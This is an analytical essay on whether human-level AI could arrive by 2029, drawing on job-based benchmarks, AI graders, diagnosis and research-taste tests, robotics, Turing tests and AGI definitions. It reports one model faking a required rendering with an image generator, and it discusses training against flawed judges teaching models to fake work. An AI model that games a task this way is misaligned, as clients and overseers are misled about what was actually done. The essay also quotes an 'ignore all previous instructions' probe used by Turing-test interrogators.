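AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. Most definitions of human-level AI also cover law, management, teaching and care, where feedback is slow or people disagree about what counts as good work. A lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract holds up, and a head teacher may never learn whether a new timetable helped. People who expect human-level AI by 2029 have to believe that the skills models gain from checkable tasks will carry over to this other work, or that developers will soon find another way to train models for it.

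### Tests built from real jobs

OpenAI built a test called GDPval from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations that people do largely at a computer. Professionals wrote the tasks and took an average of seven hours to do each one. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list and the relevant international standards. Other experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and pick the better one, or call it a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

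The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already sold to clients on Upwork. In one, the client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm, to go with a recorded voiceover. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. Three reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest result, 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

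A third test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The AI has to find the files it needs among files from unrelated projects.

Developers have since moved on to newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September launch announcement, reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work on which GPT-5.6 scored 18.1%. The gain was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use, from 53.6% to 59.3%. Astra also leads on GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it met all the experts' criteria on only a third of the tasks.

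| Test | Work | Average time for a person | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts rate it at least equal to a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI marker finds the required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them multimedia | 29 hours | Reviewers think a client would accept it | 15.8% (July 2026) |
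| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | | The answer meets every criterion | 33.2% (September 2026) |

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* has more recent results on GDPval's tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead. But it ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how they now compare with people.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks and 4% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, so the gap probably isn't due to the freelance projects taking people four times as long. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

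This is a problem for forecasts based on METR's time horizon, which assume that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for AI. The assumption seems to hold for programming but not for freelance work in general, at least while models succeed at so little of it.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that real clients leave more unsaid than GDPval's detailed instructions do. That may be part of the explanation, but Brand and Burnham consider both tests rather clean, because the AI gets the information it needs and nothing else. The kind of output probably matters more. Reviewers must be able to judge a freelance project by looking or listening, so the index leans towards animation, design and 3D models. These require the AI to operate graphical software, and models are much worse at that than at writing. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply a realistic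 picture of it. It built a crude model, then used an image generator to fake the picture.

The marking rules also differ. GDPval counts a tie as a success, while GDP.pdf gives no credit for an answer that misses even one criterion. If each task had twelve criteria and a model met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 32% of the tasks, though a client might still find most of its answers useful.

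So 15.8% probably understates how well AI does ordinary desk work, and 74% overstates it. Neither test covers a whole job. The AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, with no client changing the request halfway through. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that depends on dealing with people, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on these tests to change office jobs much as coding agents changed programming. People would still have jobs, but they would spend more of their time delegating and checking.

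The scores are rising quickly, though. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success grew about sevenfold in the nine months to July. At that rate, AI would succeed on half the projects by early 2027 and on 90% around the start of 2028. This projection is shaky because it rests on only two data points, and the testers also improved the set-up between them by giving agents up to 24 hours, a bigger budget and a second AI that criticises their work before they hand it in. Still, the low score in 2025 is weak evidence that AI will be unable to do such work in 2029.

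### Can AI mark the work instead?

If AI could grade this kind of work reliably, developers could train models on it much as they do on mathematics. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens each project's files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The center set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about as much of the older models' work as human reviewers did, roughly 3%, and then tested it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. It also accepted 2.3 times as many of Claude Opus 4.8's projects as the reviewers did.

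The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because judging requires the same skills as the work. A judge that can't use 3D software won't notice that the bathroom picture doesn't match the 3D model. Training against such a judge could easily teach an AI model to produce better fakes. But the judge ranked the AI models nearly correctly, so its scores contain some useful information, and judges should improve as models get better at using software. It is less clear that judges will improve faster than the models they evaluate.

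### Diagnosis and research judgment

Medical diagnosis is less clear-cut than mathematics, but it usually has a right answer. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the New England Journal of Medicine cases it was tested on, and reached the right answer at lower cost than doctors did.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that a panel of 21 American and British doctors solved about 20% of the 304 interactive cases, but had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They were also all generalists, and in practice many of the hardest cases would go to a specialist.

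The result is good evidence that AI's success extends beyond mathematics and code to expert judgment with incomplete information, but weaker evidence about the rest of a doctor's job. A simulated case doesn't require noticing that a patient looks worse than yesterday or persuading a frightened patient to have a biopsy.

Models do much worse when the only standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Groups of four researchers scored AI-written proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude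 Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

TASTE is a small test, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is weak evidence of which model is best. The comparison with people is also a bit unfair. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that the models, unlike the researchers, had no chance to talk the proposals over. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One of the test's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed the question. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the experts could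 also be wrong. Still, if general improvement in AI brought good research judgment with it, models this strong at other work should have done better.

AI does some parts of research well and others badly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on taste in experimental research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) cite analyses of this kind of taste in which AI now exceeds an expert baseline. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar in their field had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

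*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar. It gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. Across 90,000 proposals, the models matched the scientists on broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. This method would give a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else had, so it partly measures how conventional the models are.

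In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post about automating safety research, frmsaul (2026) calls problems with an easily checked numerical score "number-go-up tasks". Even if AI did all of these, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Managers and teachers do a good deal of this.

### Physical work

HLMI and FAOL also require machines that can cook, nurse and repair roofs. Driverless cars are probably the most successful robots that work among the public. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

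But getting that far took more than a decade, and Yann LeCun points out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could. He also complains that no robot can do a ten-year-old's chores, a limitation that affects many occupations besides driving.

Robots are harder to train than language models because nobody has a record of human touch and movement comparable to the text on the internet. A robot practising in the real world can't run a thousand times faster than a person, and it may break things. Simulation helps, but cloth, food and human bodies are difficult to simulate well. Better AI could speed up all of this. HLMI requires machines that can do each physical task more cheaply than a worker. Nobody has to build them by the million, but three years is very little time to design and test them. Physical work therefore makes HLMI and FAOL much less likely than AGI by 2029.

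### Employment and output

AI had not had a large effect on employment or output by October 2026, as Todd noted in his review of forecasts.

This is poor evidence about what AI can do, partly because firms are slow to adopt it. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025. Even if AI had halved the time each of those tasks took, it would have saved under 3% of working time, which is hard to distinguish from productivity growth in an ordinary good year. Output figures also miss most of what people gain from free or cheap services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, equal to about half a percent of the economy.

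Employment may also change late and then quickly. If AI can do half of an insurance clerk's tasks, the insurer still needs someone for the other half, and cheaper claims handling may bring in more customers. The job disappears only when AI can do nearly all of it.

The data do count against the claim that today's models can already do most office jobs well and cheaply with little setup. If they could, online freelancing would probably have collapsed by now, since clients can switch to AI between projects. But hardly anyone who predicts AGI by 2029 thinks it is already here.

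### From AI research to other work

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and sees top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as a later milestone in the same research. Tadepalli objects that this step, from SAR to TED-AI, is the one that people with later dates usually dispute. An AI researcher can get experimental results overnight, but they don't show it how a good nurse calms a patient or how a sales director decides whom to promote. Someone has to collect that information, and much of it has never been written down. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

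The usual reply is that better researchers would find ways to learn from less data. We know this is possible because a trainee accountant becomes useful after seeing far fewer accounts than a language model has. Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models can't yet learn on the job, expects automated researchers to solve that problem. There is also a large financial incentive. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that if many kinds of valuable automation are held up because the work is hard to judge, a lot of effort will go into overcoming that difficulty.

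This reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. Customer support gives feedback within minutes, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person could master a company's support work in weeks. But a new way of teaching children to read may take a school year to judge, no matter how capable the researcher is. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived at the end of 2027, it could run many such trials at once, but only two one after another before the end of 2029. It might not need these trials to teach as well as an average teacher, since teachers have written a great deal about their work.

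There is little evidence yet that skill at one hard-to-grade task transfers to others. The TASTE researcher who answered the critics argued that models would probably be much stronger already if training for one benchmark of such tasks improved their performance on the rest. He also thought that many such benchmarks would help developers find training methods whose gains carry over to other tasks.

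### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test of transfer would be for developers to train two copies of a model, giving one much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Experts would then compare how well the two draft contracts, plan lessons and choose research projects, without knowing which was which. If the extra training produced large gains on all of these tasks, the case for 2029 would no longer depend on finding a new way to grade such work. AI companies could run this experiment now, and may have done so privately.

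Research judgment would be better tested against results than against expert opinion. A funder could have models and experienced researchers each rank a hundred proposals, have a random selection of them carried out, and see whose rankings better predicted which ones worked. That might take a year in machine learning and much longer in medicine.

Testing whole jobs requires a longer trial. A few dozen firms could give an agent the same access, manager and training as a new employee for six months, in roles such as account manager or paralegal, and record how often a colleague had to step in. Comparing the first month with the sixth would also show whether the agent was learning the job. Brand and Burnham likewise want tests of complete work in its usual messy setting. If agents needed no more help than new employees by the end of 2027, most doubts about AGI by 2029 would be hard to maintain.

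## Which definitions of human-level AI could be met by 2029

An agent that did as well as a new employee for six months would convince most people that AI had reached human level. Some definitions of human-level AI are easier to meet than that, and others are much harder. AI met the easiest one in 2025 by passing for a person in a short typed conversation.

### Five minutes of conversation

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited university students and online workers. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked which one they thought was the person. In games with GPT-4.5, interrogators picked the model 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute version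 with GPT-5.

The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human. A score of 50% means they couldn't tell the machine from the human. The persona was an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
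|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The interrogators were not very demanding, making small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. They also did well when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Jones and Bergen suggest the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy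 nineteen-year-old.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a model passing a Turing test in Finland and argues that the result depends partly on how well participants understand what AI can and can't do. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of this kind, but they didn't set out to recruit experts.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil does.

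The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out in full, are much stricter than Jones and Bergen's. A committee of three, made up of the two men or their nominees and a neutral member, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

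- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

A 15-minute game falls far short of this. Interrogators in those games exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness, or 44 in all. A judge who kept up that pace for two hours with one candidate would exchange about 350, enough to go back over a life story for contradictions, or to teach the candidate a new card game and see whether it improves. Even the fictional judge in Kurzweil's 1999 book needed about twenty minutes, longer than any of Jones and Bergen's games. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

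*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure for the Turing test comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000, and he did not make it the standard. In an interview transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that a valid test goes on for hours and needs a judge who knows what computers can do.

Even a computer that imitated a person perfectly could lose, because if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, it would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time. But Kurzweil gets several chances, because any committee member who raises the money can call for a session before the final one in 2029, and each session has at least three trials. The general rules don't specify how many of those trials the computer must pass.

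In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about Kurzweil's bet, and in October 2025 they gave him an 85% chance of winning. Their median date for an AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. The two tests sound alike, so either the details matter a lot or the forecasters were inconsistent.

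The bet looks winnable by 2029, but much depends on whether anyone builds a system to win it. Such a system would have to hide how much it knows and keep up an invented life story for two hours, and few customers want that from an assistant.

### Metaculus's four conditions

The main Metaculus question on AGI requires a similar test and three other achievements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists the conditions:

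- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine, and everyone can send images and audio as well as text. There seems to have been no such demonstration yet. Audio could be a weak point. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges accepted human speakers as human 87% of the time in English, but no speech system more than 38% of the time. The systems included GPT-4o and others that are now old.
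- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions. No known system has done this.
- Average 90% on a large set of exam questions known as MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported that models already scored over 90%. An average doesn't rule out one bad subject, but this condition is probably met.
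- Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt. Today's coding models can very likely do this, though developers now mostly report harder tests.

One system has to do all four. It should also be able to explain its exam answers and describe its progress while it builds the car, so a chatbot with a robot controller attached wouldn't qualify.

The robot is the biggest obstacle, but the car and the Turing test each require only one successful demonstration. A company could spend months preparing a robot for the car task alone, which is far easier than building robots that can work in any factory. The condition could well be met by 2029 if someone thinks it worth the effort.

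### The abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses a theory that psychologists built from a century of human intelligence tests, which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper gives ten of these abilities 10% each, and a total of 100% is AGI. Its many co-authors include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who had disagreed sharply about AI and mathematics a few months earlier.

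| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 still scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Inferring unstated rules from feedback |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Memory for sounds |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | Avoiding invented facts |
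| Vision | 0% | 4% | Visual reasoning and scanning |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Seven of ten tests, including reaction time |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Later models don't seem to have official scores. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples in August 2026. Later models would probably score above zero on some of the abilities where earlier ones scored zero. For instance, GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can infer unstated rules from feedback.

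GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that pace a model would reach 100% in early 2029, but the projection is unreliable because none of the gain came from long-term storage. This category covers tasks like recalling the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

Today's agents can do some of this by keeping notes or rereading long transcripts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a method that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But human graders score the test, and a grader who only cares whether the model recalls the film might give several points for good notes.

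*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten abilities because high scores on some can hide a zero on another. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh for such a useful system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They warn that a model with 90% overall but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

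To reach 100% by 2029, AI systems would need a real solution to memory, far fewer invented facts, and better hearing and vision. The score doesn't require a robot or specialist professional skills, so a machine could reach 100% and still be unable to audit a company.

### Every office job

LEAP counts a system as AGI if it beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost. The Forecasting Research Institute compares systems with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs.

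The cost limit is generous. If a professional charges $60 an hour and takes seven hours, the AI can use $2,100 worth of computing on the same task, five times the professional's fee. The skill requirement is harder to meet, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index shows whether AI can outperform nine in ten people in a field.

"Every" is the most demanding word in the definition, because AI has to meet the standard in the last remaining occupation before it counts as AGI. Suppose that by 2028 AI outperforms the best accountants, programmers and lawyers, but not psychotherapists. It would transform the economy, but it wouldn't be AGI under this definition. Psychotherapy counts as non-physical work because nearly all of it is talking, and it could be slow for AI to master because it can take months to find out whether a patient is better. The 10% allowance wouldn't help, because it applies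 to tasks within an occupation and not to whole occupations.

To meet the definition by 2029, models would have to become dependable on long, messy projects and learn how a particular workplace operates, in fields where developers can't easily grade the results. That could happen if automated research goes as well as its proponents expect, but it is much less likely in every occupation than in most. Kurzweil's current standard, matching any human at anything that human can do, is harder still, because a machine would have to equal the best person in each field, not just the top tenth.

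### Physical work as well

HLMI adds physical tasks and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people. Even if a working design for each task is enough, engineers would need to develop robots within three years that can draw blood from a frightened child and plaster a ceiling for less than a nurse or a plasterer earns.

Once machines can do every task, full automation of labor (FAOL) should follow almost automatically, but 80,000 Hours suggests that survey respondents may imagine people still keeping a few jobs, such as priest. If a congregation insists on a human priest, being human is part of the job, and on that reading no machine could ever meet the definition.

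### Moving the goalposts

Each side in this debate accuses the other of changing the standard. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, then criticised Marcus for citing ten requirements from a bet when he had already helped to write *A Definition of AGI*. It said several of those requirements look more like superintelligence.

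This has some merit, but Marcus's demands were already high before the recent progress. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a bet Marcus offered Elon Musk on AGI by 2029. One condition was that AI turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Most people couldn't do that, and AI now looks close to doing it. It is also unclear whether Astra meets the easier definition Marcus signed in 2025. Forrester itself admits that what the model learns "dies with the run", which would leave it with little or nothing for long-term storage.

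Huang's announcement is the clearest example of an optimist lowering the standard, because it didn't define AGI and so nobody can show that AGI hasn't arrived. Forrester at least published its criteria in August 2025, thirteen months before it declared them met. But its "competent AGI" only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which excludes most of what "general" means. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an odder standard, reportedly used by OpenAI and Microsoft, that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a product can make billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone does.

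One way to check an accusation of moving the goalposts is to see when the definition was written. Someone who accepted the five-minute Turing test until a machine passed it has moved the goalposts, but someone who now dismisses it as too short may only be applying the rules of the 2002 bet, which predate ChatGPT by twenty years. The table uses only definitions published before anyone claimed to have met them.

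| Definition | State in December 2026 | Main obstacle to meeting it by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Short Turing test with ordinary judges | Met at 5 and 15 minutes, with a persona | None |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | No known test under these conditions | Two hours of questions from each judge, and someone willing to build a system for it |
| Metaculus's AGI question | Exam condition probably met, programming condition very likely within reach | A robot that can build the model car |
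| Cognitive profile of an educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, no known official score since | Long-term memory |
| LEAP's AGI | Good results on some desk tasks, poor on many freelance projects | Reaching the top tenth in every non-physical occupation |
| HLMI | Far from met | Robots that do every physical task more cheaply than people |
| FAOL | Far from met | The same robots, and jobs in which customers want a human |
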